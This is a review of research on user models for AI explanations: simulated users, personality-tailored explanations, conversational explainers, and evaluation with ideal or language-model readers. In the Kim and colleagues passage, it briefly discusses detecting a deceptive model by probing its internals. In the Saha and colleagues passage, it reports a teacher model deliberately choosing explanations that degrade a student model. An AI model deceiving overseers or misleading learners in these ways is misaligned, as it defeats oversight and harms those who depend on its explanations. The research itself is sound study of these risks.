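In the counterfactual half of the study, participants had to change one feature as little as possible to make the AI give the other output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) originally proposed the test in this form, along with forward simulation. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the output for an altered case, which is easier to do on a large scale. The results of the two versions aren't comparable, because guessing between two outputs is right half the time, whereas a random change to a wine may hardly ever change the output. The 43.6% above is therefore not worse than chance.

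In Hase and Bansal's version, people were right about 63% of the time before they saw explanations. Only one of the five methods tested clearly helped. It showed people the known example that the system scored as most similar to the case, and it raised their accuracy by 9.5 points. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

CoXAM includes four strategies for making the change. A user can calculate it, estimate it by feel, push a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeat a change from an earlier trial. One interviewee, who wanted to make a mushroom's total negative, divided 290 by 90, the weight for height, and got a little over 3, so he considered reducing the height by 4. Repeating an earlier change is quick, but it was the least accurate strategy in the simulations.

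The simulations also point to a failure caused by the explanation rather than the reader. When simulated users pushed a wine across one of the tree's visible thresholds, they reversed the tree's own output 61% of the time but the AI's output only 33% of the time. The tree agreed with the AI on 90% of the wines in the study, yet its thresholds were often in the wrong place. Someone could read such a tree perfectly and still fail to reverse the AI's output. No user model would fix that, because the explanation itself has to be more faithful near the point where the AI's output changes.

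CoXAM fitted this task less well, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points across groups. It was slightly better at predicting which feature people would change than a baseline that assumes they choose features in proportion to their importance to the AI. But the BICs in the paper include no penalty for CoXAM's parameters here. With a penalty for all three, CoXAM would have a worse BIC than the baseline in four of the six conditions.

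Written explanations leave more room for interpretation than trees and weights. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) observes that people infer different things from the same text, so it tells them to judge only what the explanation logically entails. If the explanation entails nothing about the altered case, that case doesn't count. This makes the test more consistent by having people imitate one user model, but readers outside the test get no such instruction.

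In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations of its original answers and 63.4% of the time with them. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some later tests of this kind, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use a language model as the reader instead of a person.

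### From fitting people to helping them

Neither study gave participants explanations chosen by CoAX or CoXAM, so a good fit to people's answers does not show that explanations designed with the models help them. A model can predict most answers correctly and still be wrong about which of two displays would work better for someone.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to predict how displays would work under new conditions, with 100 simulated users in each. In the simulations, adding features to a case made users less accurate when the display showed no scores, but more accurate when it showed signed scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that CoAX does not account for the effort of reading extra bars. CoXAM does, so it might predict that people would skip some of them.

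The models are also based on a narrow group of people. The strategies came from students at one university, and the comprehension questions removed a third of the people recruited for the CoAX study and nearly half of those recruited for CoXAM. Such screening is normal and keeps out careless answers, but it also removes the people most likely to misread an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that experts may use other strategies and that CoAX underrepresents marginalised groups.

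*COGENT* (2026), which simulates people using computer interfaces, calls for preregistered studies with people and for tests on tasks and participants not used to build the model. For CoAX, that would mean fitting the model to one group, using it to choose displays for another, and comparing the results with giving everyone the same display. Signed scores would be hard to beat as that single display because, when visible, they gave the highest average accuracy in all three tasks. The model would have to identify the people or cases for which another display works better.

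Both papers suggest optimising explanations as Li and Yin did, but with a network trained on simulated users' decisions. Both also warn of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. An explanation that is ideal for forward simulation may not support counterfactual simulation or appropriate trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats users' ability to predict the AI's outputs as a minimal requirement that does not necessarily improve performance when people and AI work together.

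An explanation method could also overfit to the simulated reader's habits. A simulated user who adds up every bar still reads the evidence correctly when it is spread over many small bars. A method that optimised explanations for that user could therefore produce displays like the one for the invented wine, where anyone who looks only at the longest bar gets the wrong answer.

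## Explanations tailored to personality, expertise and past behaviour

CoAX infers how someone reads an explanation from a long series of their predictions, which a new user hasn't made yet. An explainer could instead start from characteristics it can learn in advance, such as age, schooling, personality or experience with AI, or from a record of how the person has dealt with information before. Such a user model is useful only if it improves explanations for at least some people, and several well-known studies never tested whether theirs did.

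### Traits that predict success and traits that change the best explanation

Suppose researchers measure a trait, divide people into high and low scorers, and test how well they predict an AI system's output after seeing either a text or a chart. All the figures are invented. In the first case, the trait predicts success:

| | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 80% | 70% |
| Low scorers | 60% | 50% |

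High scorers do 20 points better than low scorers with either explanation. But the text is best for everyone, so knowing a user's score would not help in choosing which explanation to show.

In the second case, the best explanation changes with the trait:

| | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 80% | 60% |
| Low scorers | 60% | 80% |

If the groups are the same size, accuracy is 70% when everyone gets the same explanation and 80% with perfect tailoring. An explainer that often put users in the wrong group would lose that gain, as in the earlier example of novices and experts.

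The text column is the same in both tables, so a study that showed everyone the text would find a 20-point gap in either case and couldn't distinguish the two patterns. A study that used both formats but compared only the groups' overall averages would miss the second pattern, because both groups average 70%.

The useful quantity is the interaction, which is how much the advantage of text over chart differs between the groups. It is (80 − 70) − (60 − 50) = 0 in the first table and (80 − 60) − (60 − 80) = 40 in the second. Even a real interaction may not change which format an explainer should choose. If the chart column were 75% and 40%, text would help low scorers more than high scorers, but it would still be better for both groups.

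Interactions are also hard to detect. When groups are the same size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the overall gap between high and low scorers, so detecting an interaction as large as that gap takes about four times as many people.

### Two studies that showed everyone the same explanation

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to check the work of a program that sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten most influential words in each comment. The researchers recorded age, gender and self-rated experience with AI, and used a ten-item questionnaire to measure the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Afterwards, participants took a 15-point test on how the program worked.

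Only age and openness predicted the test score, and people who were older or more open scored lower. Each additional ten years of age was associated with a score about half a point lower. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that the openness result is a measurement error, because the short questionnaire measures that trait least well.

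They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and ask whether personalisation by such fine-grained traits is a "rabbit hole". They also suggest that taking age into account could improve understanding. The study can't settle either point, because it tested only one kind of explanation, LIME's highlights. Older users might do better with another display, but so might everyone else. A trait that made no difference to how well people understood the highlights could still matter for choosing between highlights and, say, example comments.

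Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, set out to check this result with better measures. They also had 149 participants, all of whom had answered at least half of a ten-question test on machine learning correctly. They measured personality with a 44-item questionnaire, and experience by the test score, a self-rating, hours spent with machine-learning tools, and how much of the person's job involved those tools.

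Participants guessed whether each of eight people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000. They then judged the same people again with a model's prediction and a chart of SHAP scores. The researchers had chosen borderline cases, and the model was right about four of the eight. On average, participants changed 34% of their answers. In 22% of cases they relied on the model inappropriately, either giving up a right answer to agree with the model or keeping a wrong answer when the model was right.

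The other outcomes were changes in trust, confidence in one's own answers, and confidence in the AI. None of the five outcomes measures understanding. Nobody saw the predictions without the SHAP charts, so the study can't separate reactions to the explanation from reactions to the prediction.

In linear models, none of demographics, experience or personality predicted any outcome on its own, apart from a borderline effect of gender on trust. Combining them improved the predictions only slightly. Each extra correct answer on the machine-learning test was associated with 0.1 points more confidence in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6.

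Khadar and colleagues then tried models that allow curves, and found three relationships. People with higher test scores relied on the AI inappropriately less often, gender predicted the change in trust, and conscientiousness predicted the change in confidence, which rose, dipped and rose again as conscientiousness increased. But 12 characteristics and five outcomes make 60 pairs, and about three of those would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Two of the three had p-values below 0.01, which chance would produce less often, so those two relationships may be real.

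In a model that included all the characteristics, the effects of neuroticism and openness also depended on experience. These are interactions between two traits, but tailoring explanations requires knowing how a trait interacts with the choice of explanation, which no analysis of a single display can reveal.

The study's most useful finding for designers may be that self-reported experience and test scores relate differently to reliance on the AI. People who reported more experience were more likely to describe leaning towards the AI's opinion (correlations of 0.28 to 0.33), although the AI was no better than chance on these cases. People who scored higher on the test less often relied on it inappropriately. Self-rated experience and test scores correlated at only 0.29, though screening out low scorers may have lowered the correlation. An explainer that asks users whether they are experts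 may therefore get a very different user model from one that tests them.

### Ordering an explanation by what the user wrote before

Khadar and colleagues recommend recording how people use explanations over time instead of relying on a few stable traits. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, built user models from a small record of this kind and did adapt the explanations. Their 122 participants first wrote interpretations of four situations, such as choosing a phone plan or a cleaning service. Each situation came with six pieces of information: the price, how to get access, what the offer includes, what the experience is like, when it is available, and the conditions of use.

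A program compared what each person had written with the six pieces of information to estimate which ones mattered most to that person. It also recorded which pieces the person tended to mention together. The resulting profile set the order of six fixed sentences about a newly recommended film, exhibition, cooking workshop or concert. Someone who wrote mostly about price, and often mentioned travel in the same sentence, would read about price first and travel second.

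Each participant saw four recommendations, each ordered in a different way. After the text disappeared, they answered two multiple-choice questions about it.

| Basis for the order | Correct answers | Agreed that they understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile of the other participants | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
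| Language model given the person's own profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

The comparison with another participant's profile is the strongest part of the design. Every profile was used once for its owner and once for somebody else, so both conditions used the same 122 orders and differed only in who read them. A generally good order would have helped both conditions equally. The difference of 20.5 percentage points therefore comes from the match between person and order, an effect that Nimmo and colleagues and Khadar and colleagues could not test. Like Shu and colleagues' comparison of hints, it gives a minimum for the loss that a wrong user model causes in real people.

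The differences in correct answers were highly significant, while the differences in acceptance could easily have been chance, so people understood more without clearly becoming easier to persuade. For the concert, however, the language model's orders did better (78.3% against 73.4%). That model, the small Mistral-7B, also had the recommendation itself as input and could adapt the order to it.

This effect is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences, and it comes from one study with volunteers from lecture halls and social media. No group read an order chosen by a human editor or one that simply ranked the six topics by importance. The simple ranking might have worked as well, since the estimated weights determined nearly all of the order and the pairing step changed it for only 28 people. The questions tested whether people understood and remembered facts about a film or a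 concert, not whether they could predict what the recommender would suggest next, so the study doesn't show that the method would improve forward simulation.

### Explaining hints to students

Researchers in Vancouver have gone further than most in moving from a correlation involving a user's trait to an explanation adapted to that trait. Their tutoring program teaches an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints, and gives hints when a student seems to be learning poorly. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) tested a version that let students click to see why they had received a hint. It compared 24 students who opened these explanations with 17 who had no access to them, and measured 11 of the students' characteristics with standard psychological tests.

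Both groups learned about equally well on average. But students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, and those high in it tended to learn less, as in the second invented table. The p-value for this interaction was 0.035. With 11 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about a third of the time. The comparison also left out six students who had access to explanations but never opened one, so the two groups were no longer strictly random.

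The effect of explanations also depended on reading proficiency. Strong readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing. The obvious cause is that the explanations contained a lot of text. If a shorter explanation would suit everybody, this difference might not call for a user model.

The follow-up, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), recruited only students who were low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the earlier study, students low in need for cognition had paid less attention to the explanations. For 20 of the new recruits, the first page of the explanation opened with each hint, and a message discouraged them from closing it quickly. The other 16 had to click to open the explanation,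 as in the earlier study.

Students whose explanation window opened automatically looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. They achieved about 70% of the possible improvement in test scores, compared with 20% in the other group. That difference is nearly three standard deviations, which is very large for such a small change, and the result needs to be replicated with more students.

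Even if the result holds up, it shows only that students with these traits did better when the explanation opened automatically. The study didn't test this on students with other traits. If they would benefit too, the program should open the explanation for everyone and skip the personality test. The only evidence that this might harm students with other traits is the uncertain interaction from 2019.

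### Finding whom an explanation serves badly

A coarse measure of understanding can hide differences between users. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) studied 69 people who predicted an AI system's moves in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. About half saw the original explanations, and the rest saw a version redesigned to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles.

Marking each prediction right or wrong ignores how wrong it was. The alternative uses the system's own estimate of each move's value, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing:

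error = |value of the move the AI chose − value of the move the user predicted|.

Suppose the AI chooses a move worth 40 points. One user predicts a move worth 38 and another predicts a move worth −30. Both are wrong, but the first is off by 2 points and the second by 70. The first user may have understood the system well and guessed wrongly between two good moves.

Marking predictions right or wrong showed a difference between the two versions of the explanations only on the last of 17 predictions. Loss in Value showed visible differences on six. The researchers traced these to a new list of the AI's five best moves on its previous turn. The list was a good guide until the game changed suddenly and made it out of date, but people who had seen it still chose from it.

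A questionnaire sorted participants by five problem-solving styles. Participants were classed as "Abi-like" if they had at least three of a set of traits that includes caution about technology and low confidence with it, and as "Tim-like" otherwise. On one move, Abi-like participants did worse with the redesigned explanations, while Tim-like participants did well with either version. On another, the redesign helped Abi-like participants and made no difference to Tim-like ones. On the last move, the two groups reacted in opposite ways. Marking answers as right or wrong hid several of these differences.

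Hamid and colleagues judged most of these differences by eye, from small groups of participants and single moves, so some are probably noise. The differences also give little reason to choose a version by problem-solving style, because the better version for Abi-like participants changed from move to move. Removing the list when it goes out of date could fix the problem without any user model.

Women's predictions had significantly smaller errors than men's, a difference that also hadn't shown up when predictions were marked only as right or wrong. Women did better with both versions, so gender predicted success here but was no help in choosing which explanation to show.

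### Writing for a level of education

A system can be told its user's education level and still fail to write for it. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. For 400 questions, raters who didn't know the intended level guessed it correctly only about half the time, when random guessing would give a third. Most of the answers seemed to be written for high-school readers. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also chose existing web texts for each level, and raters placed 79% of those correctly.

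In a second study, people at each level of education judged whether an explanation told them something new that connected with what they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 answers that raters had placed at the right level, yet participants found the web texts about 20% more informative in relative terms. People with graduate degrees in physics did worst with GPT-4, finding the version written for their level informative for just 19% of questions.

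These are people's own judgements, and nobody tested what they had learned. The researchers also chose the competing texts, and this version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better. Still, the results show a loss beyond that caused by misspecification, because the text could be unsuitable even when the description of the reader was correct.

Education is also a rough proxy for knowledge, since someone with a doctorate in psychology may know little physics. It invites stereotypes, too. When GPT-4 wrote for the elementary level, it often added details such as "playing in the park", although the intended readers were adults, so Joshi and colleagues had to prompt it to leave such details out.

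### Satisfaction and good decisions

Long before language models, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, tested whether personalised explanations help people choose films and cameras. Their user model recorded which features mattered to a person, and the personalised explanations described each item by those features. They measured effectiveness by

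rating after reading the explanation − rating after trying the item.

A good explanation brings the difference between the rating a user expects to give an item and the rating they give after trying it close to zero. If a user expects to rate a film 6 but rates it 3 after watching it, the explanation has oversold the film by three points. In some of the experiments, participants read online reviews instead of trying the item, and in another they watched the films.

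Personalisation made Tintarev and Masthoff's explanations less effective, contrary to their expectations, though it may have made people more satisfied with them. Mentioning the features someone cares about can persuade them to choose an item without helping them judge it. For instance, earlier researchers had found that mentioning a viewer's favourite actor was strongly persuasive, but that actor can appear in a bad film.

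Satisfaction can also mislead in the other direction. In Bahel and colleagues' study, the students who learned much more tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing, although the difference was not significant. In Nimmo and colleagues' data, people's perceived understanding of the system had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.01). Munduku and Negre's participants, by contrast, felt they understood more in the condition where they actually understood more.

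People's preference for a personalised explanation does not show that they understand it better. Chambers, in *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles*, adapted explanations to neuroticism, extroversion and anxiety about AI, and tested whether they matched users' preferences. Bahel and colleagues describe another study in which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. The patients might still have understood more from the detailed explanations.

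### Collecting personal information

Nimmo and colleagues doubt that people would complete a long questionnaire for a system they rarely use. Bahel and colleagues hope to detect traits automatically from clicks and eye movements, and Khadar and colleagues suggest logs that could include a person's mood. This would save users effort, but a system could then infer personality traits that they never chose to disclose.

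Munduku and Negre's profiles also take some work, since they need four written answers. But a list of what someone tends to mention first, such as price or travel, is less sensitive than a neuroticism score. Users could also read the list and correct it themselves.

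## Explainers that correct their user model during a conversation

In a conversation, an explainer can start with a rough guess about the user and revise it when the user gets lost, whereas a personality score or reading profile has to be right before the explanation begins. Some planners similarly ask what the user knows before they explain a plan. In *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, Moore and Paris (1992) argued that explainers have to work this way because nobody can guarantee that a user model is complete and correct. Writing a detailed model of every user by hand takes too long and introduces mistakes, and they cite doubts that programs could build such models automatically. Human advisers manage without a detailed model. In the tutoring conversations they studied, experts relied on the listener's follow-up questions, some no clearer than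 "Oh... uh... uh...".

### Working out what "Huh?" refers to

Moore and Paris's system recommends improvements to Lisp programs. Its user model is a list of the user's goals and the concepts they know. The list starts with basics that every user should know, and the system adds to it by reading the user's program. If the program contains SETQ, a command that gives a variable a value, the system adds SETQ and the concepts that go with it.

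The system plans each explanation and saves the plan, including the purpose of every part, the strategies it could have used instead, and any assumptions about the user. If a sentence needs a term that isn't on the list of terms the user knows, the system can use it anyway and record the assumption that the user knows it.

In their example, the user wants a program that is easier to maintain, and the system recommends replacing SETQ with a similar command, SETF. When the user asks why, the system answers that SETF is more general, because it can give a value to any "generalized variable", while SETQ works only on simple variables. The user's list doesn't include generalized variables, so the system records an assumption.

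The user types "Huh?". The system searches the saved plan, finds the assumption and sets out to explain the term. It could describe the broader category that generalized variables belong to, start from simple variables and generalise, or give examples. It starts from simple variables because that strategy connects with four concepts on the user's list, while the others connect with only two each. The user types "Huh?" again. This time the plan contains no assumptions to question, so the system concludes that the whole description has failed and switches to examples that the user should recognise, the two halves of a Lisp pair.

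The system can be brief because it can recover from a wrong guess about what the user knows. In its brief mode, a wrong guess leads to one more exchange instead of a failed explanation. It also has a verbose mode that defines every term missing from the list, but users who already know the terms have to read the definitions.

Recovery works best when the system has recorded what it assumed about the user. If the list had wrongly included generalized variables, the system would have had no recorded assumption to revisit after "Huh?". It would have tried to replan the whole explanation or, if it had no other strategy, shown a menu of questions that included "What is a generalized variable?". The system also doesn't check whether the user holds false beliefs, such as a mistaken idea of what SETF does. Moore and Paris report no tests with users.

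### Estimating a listener from clicks and questions

Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, built a program that explains the board game Quarto. It tracks how well the listener has understood each fact and estimates the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. Listeners can click a smiley to show whether they are following, or type a question. After each step, a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) updates the four estimates. Positive feedback suggests expertise, because self-rated experts gave more of it in an earlier study. Any feedback suggests attentiveness, typed questions suggest cooperativeness, and unusually slow typing with many deletions suggests a high mental load.

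The following update uses invented probabilities and assumes the listener's state has not changed since the last step. Low, medium and high expertise count as 0, 0.5 and 1, and the listener has just clicked the positive smiley.

| Expertise | Belief before | Chance of positive feedback | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4 |
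| High | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4 |

The expected expertise *E* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A decision process then compares sequences of possible moves. The program can introduce a new fact, go over an earlier one or answer a question, and it can do each of these in several ways. For a new fact of complexity *c*, from 1 to 3, it predicts how well the listener will understand each version:

plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5*E* / *c*)

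comparison with another game: 0.5 × (1 + *E*² / *c*)

For a simple fact (*c* = 1), the plain statement was slightly better than the comparison before the click, at 0.60 against 0.58. After the click, the comparison was better, at 0.68 against 0.65, so the program would point out that in chess you decide which piece to move, whereas in Quarto your opponent decides which piece you play.

Feedback changes *E* but not the formulas. If the formulas are based on the wrong assumption that beginners do not learn well from comparisons with games they know, clicks cannot correct it.

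Silence is also hard to interpret. With the same probabilities, the estimate for a listener who gives no positive feedback drops from 0.4 to 0.27, so a quiet expert comes to look like a beginner. Moore and Paris instead suggest that a user who asks nothing further about a concept has understood it.

Robrecht and colleagues tested the program only on simulated listeners, running 140 conversations with each of five listeners named after *Harry Potter* characters. The program took about 135 steps on average to finish explaining to Hermione, who gave frequent and mostly positive feedback, and about 482 for Neville, whose feedback was mostly negative. Another listener, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps. The program's estimate of her expertise fell quickly when she gave a lot of feedback but recovered only slowly when she gave little.

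These characters are sets of probabilities of giving each kind of feedback. They have no knowledge of board games and don't learn, so the simulations show that the program adapts to feedback but don't test whether its estimates are accurate or whether adapting helps anyone understand. The characters also typed questions or comments in 10% to 40% of steps, which might be more than real people would. In studies that Robrecht and colleagues cite, the relative frequency of such contributions was between 0 and 0.1 with artificial explainers and up to 0.6 with human ones.

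### Language models that teach people about themselves

A language model can learn much more from a conversation than four estimates. In what Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability, the model offers help without being asked, and over many turns it and the user each build a picture of the other. The user model can be as simple as remembering that the user hasn't heard of gravitational waves, or it can be an explicit, organised record.

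Kim and colleagues support this by arguing that AI systems are learning things that people don't know, and that people will fall behind unless the systems teach them. Learners do best on tasks slightly beyond what they can manage alone, so a teacher has to know what they can already do. Earlier researchers had taught chess grandmasters some concepts that the chess program AlphaZero uses. Kim and colleagues imagine a successor to AlphaZero that could talk, notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles to match.

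They concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, one precise and exhaustive enough to reliably detect behaviour such as deception. A model may also have little access to the causes of its behaviour, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their own grammar. They prefer other methods for models that might be deceptive, but suggest that researchers could still question such a model while altering its internal workings. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it doesn't control. They report no experiments on this or any other part of the proposal.

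Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one. Kim and colleagues consider two goals a user might have. If the user wants to learn one of the model's concepts, such as what it counts as a good answer, researchers can test the user by forward simulation on new cases. If nobody can query the concept directly, researchers can measure the user's performance on a related task, using a chess player's rating, for example. If the user wants to improve the model, researchers can check whether it changed as intended. Language models could stand in for users during development, when quick and cheap results matter more.

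None of these measures shows whether the user model helped. Testing that would take a comparison with an explainer that lacks one.

### One language model teaching another

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) made comparisons of this kind in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, with language models as both teachers and students. The models are now very old, but the experiments separate choosing when to explain from choosing what to say, two uses of a user model that are easy to confuse.

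The student answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the teacher could explain only some of them. To choose which, the teacher looked at a few examples of the student's answers with and without help, then estimated for each new question

expected benefit = student's confidence in the right answer with the teacher's explanation − confidence without it.

Explaining the 20% of questions with the highest expected benefit raised the student's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, and fell to 63% when it explained all of them, because some of its explanations were wrong. When the student reported its real confidence instead of leaving the teacher to estimate it, the peak rose to 81%, so a better user model could have added up to 10 points.

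These figures overstate how much the teacher helps, because it had the correct answers when it chose which questions to explain. When it used its own answers instead, the gain from explaining 20% of the questions fell to about 2 points, or up to 5 with a much stronger teacher.

Adapting the wording of explanations to the student helped less. The teacher worked from examples of human explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes, rather than random ones. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and even with the stronger teacher the difference could have been chance (p = 0.09). The chosen examples may also have been better explanations for any student, since Saha and colleagues did not test examples that had helped a different student.

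The same user model can also be used to harm the student. When the teacher explained the questions with the lowest expected benefit first, the student was reduced to guessing by the time the teacher had explained 60% of them. This did more damage than false content. When the teacher based its explanations on false ones, the student scored about 2 points lower than with honest explanations.

### Misreadings that users don't notice

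Moore and Paris's system waits for the user to say that something is wrong, but Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that people often don't notice when something is. They interviewed nine people about explanations of a system that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The curves don't show how much each feature contributed to the current score, but all nine participants tried to read that from them, for instance by assuming that the feature with the steepest curve was the most important.

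More information didn't reliably help. When participants saw three kinds of explanation side by side, some thought that agreement between them confirmed the misreading. The researchers then let participants question a conversational explainer, which answered with whichever explanation suited the question. One participant read the feature attribution, which did show importance, but still preferred to judge importance from the curves.

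Explanation Navigator uses the user's question to infer what they may be misreading. For example, someone who asks which feature matters most while looking at ICE curves may be about to judge importance by the slopes. A language model compares the question with written notes on what the current explanation shows, how it works and which conclusions it can't support, including misreadings from the interviews. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system displays the reason and presents an explanation that can. Its user model is therefore mostly a list of common mistakes, written in advance.

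In the main study, 316 people saw either ICE curves or a feature attribution. Some had only the explanation. Others also had a chatbot, either the full system or a version that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show but didn't offer another explanation. They had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

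| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | Explanation only | Chatbot points out limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the answerable questions about feature attribution, accuracy rose from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the full system, so people hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" more often. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of their gains. The extra time can't explain much of the full system's lead over the limited version, because those two groups took almost the same time. No group in this study used the ordinary conversational explainer, so the evidence that it leaves misreadings in place comes from the nine interviews.

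The ratings show that an explainer can't rely on users' feedback to detect misunderstanding. Participants rated the explanations about equally easy to understand whichever version they had, although those without a chatbot missed most of the limits. Few of them would have typed "Huh?", so an explainer that took silence for understanding would have recorded their misreadings as successes.

Explanation Navigator relies on users asking questions, though they don't have to notice a problem first. The study required participants to ask questions, but real users may look at a steep curve, draw the wrong conclusion and leave without asking anything. Even with the full system and compulsory questions, participants missed more than a third of the limits.

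### When more answers don't improve the user model

An explainer could ask users questions instead of relying on their complaints. One method is adaptive questioning, which uses each answer to choose the next question. Because that choice depends on the current user model, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. For example, an explainer that wrongly classifies a listener as a beginner may use its remaining questions to distinguish between kinds of beginner instead of checking the classification.

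Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, measured this effect in a different task: predicting people's answers to five questions in a values survey from their answers to other questions in it. Their user model was a set of 2,058 personas based on real Americans. A language model estimated how likely each persona was to give each possible answer. After each answer from a new user, the method used Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the personas most likely to have given that answer.

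The adaptive version always chose the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The fixed version used the same personas to choose one list of questions for everyone, and updated the weights in the same way. The table shows the prediction error (log loss; lower is better) for simulated users, whose answers came from the personas, and for 17,692 real survey respondents.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
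|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, adaptive | 1.089 | 1.068 | 1.055 | 1.043 | 1.011 |
| Simulated users, fixed | 1.104 | 1.094 | 1.080 | 1.074 | 1.029 |
| Real users, adaptive | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Real users, fixed | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.988 |

Adaptive questions were always better than a fixed list with simulated users, for whom the user model was correct. With real users, they were better at 5 and 10 questions but worse from 15 onwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive version settled too early on the wrong personas and then chose questions to distinguish among them, while the fixed list continued to ask a broader range of questions.

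The differences are small. At 20 questions, the fixed list typically gave a person's real answer a probability of about 37.6%, and the adaptive version about 36.8%. The crossover also comes from a single set of five target questions, and a list of questions picked at random did worse than the adaptive version. Most explainers can ask only a few questions, and they may still do better by adapting them. But the results contradict the idea that enough feedback will correct a user model. Asking real users all 86 available questions gave an error of 0.998, worse than the fixed list's error with 20.

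Reading too much into each answer increased the error far more than asking the wrong questions. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's estimates with personas that gave one particular answer 90% of the time. Even with a fixed list, the error then rose from 1.029 after 5 questions to 1.421 after 50, whereas the original personas reached 0.968 on the same sample of users. Each question had four possible answers, so a method that ignored the user and gave every answer a probability of 25% would have scored 1.386, which is better than the overconfident user model scored after 50 answers.

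## Ideal users and language models as substitutes for people in tests

Researchers often compare explanation methods without any users, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Instead, they use a program in place of human readers or calculate what a reader could gain from the explanations. Both approaches rely on a user model, and a wrong model can lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation.

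In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider an ideal user who knows how often each pattern of evidence occurs with each outcome, updates by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No real person does all of this, but the ideal user's performance is an upper limit on what real users could achieve with the same evidence.

### What an ideal user could gain

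In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if she orders it and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders it and the patient is healthy, and 0.5 if she doesn't order it. A biopsy is therefore worth ordering when the patient is more likely than not to have the disease.

The table applies these payoffs to 100 invented patients, grouped by what their scans show. All the doctors see the scan and an AI system's verdict, but only some see an explanation of the verdict.

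| Scan | Patients | With the disease | Ideal user | Doctors without explanation | Doctors with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sign | 20 | 18 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| Faint sign | 20 | 16 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Biopsy for 10, of whom 8 have the disease |
| Harmless shadow | 10 | 1 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| Nothing unusual | 50 | 5 | No biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy |
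| **Average payoff** | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Someone who knew only that 40% of patients have the disease would never order a biopsy and would average 0.50. Guo and colleagues define three values, which in this example are:

- **Theoretic value:** 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14, the most that anyone could gain by using the evidence.
- **Human-complementary value:** 0.64 − 0.54 = 0.10, the part of that gain that the doctors' own decisions don't already capture.
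- **Behavioural value:** 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03, the explanation's effect on real doctors.

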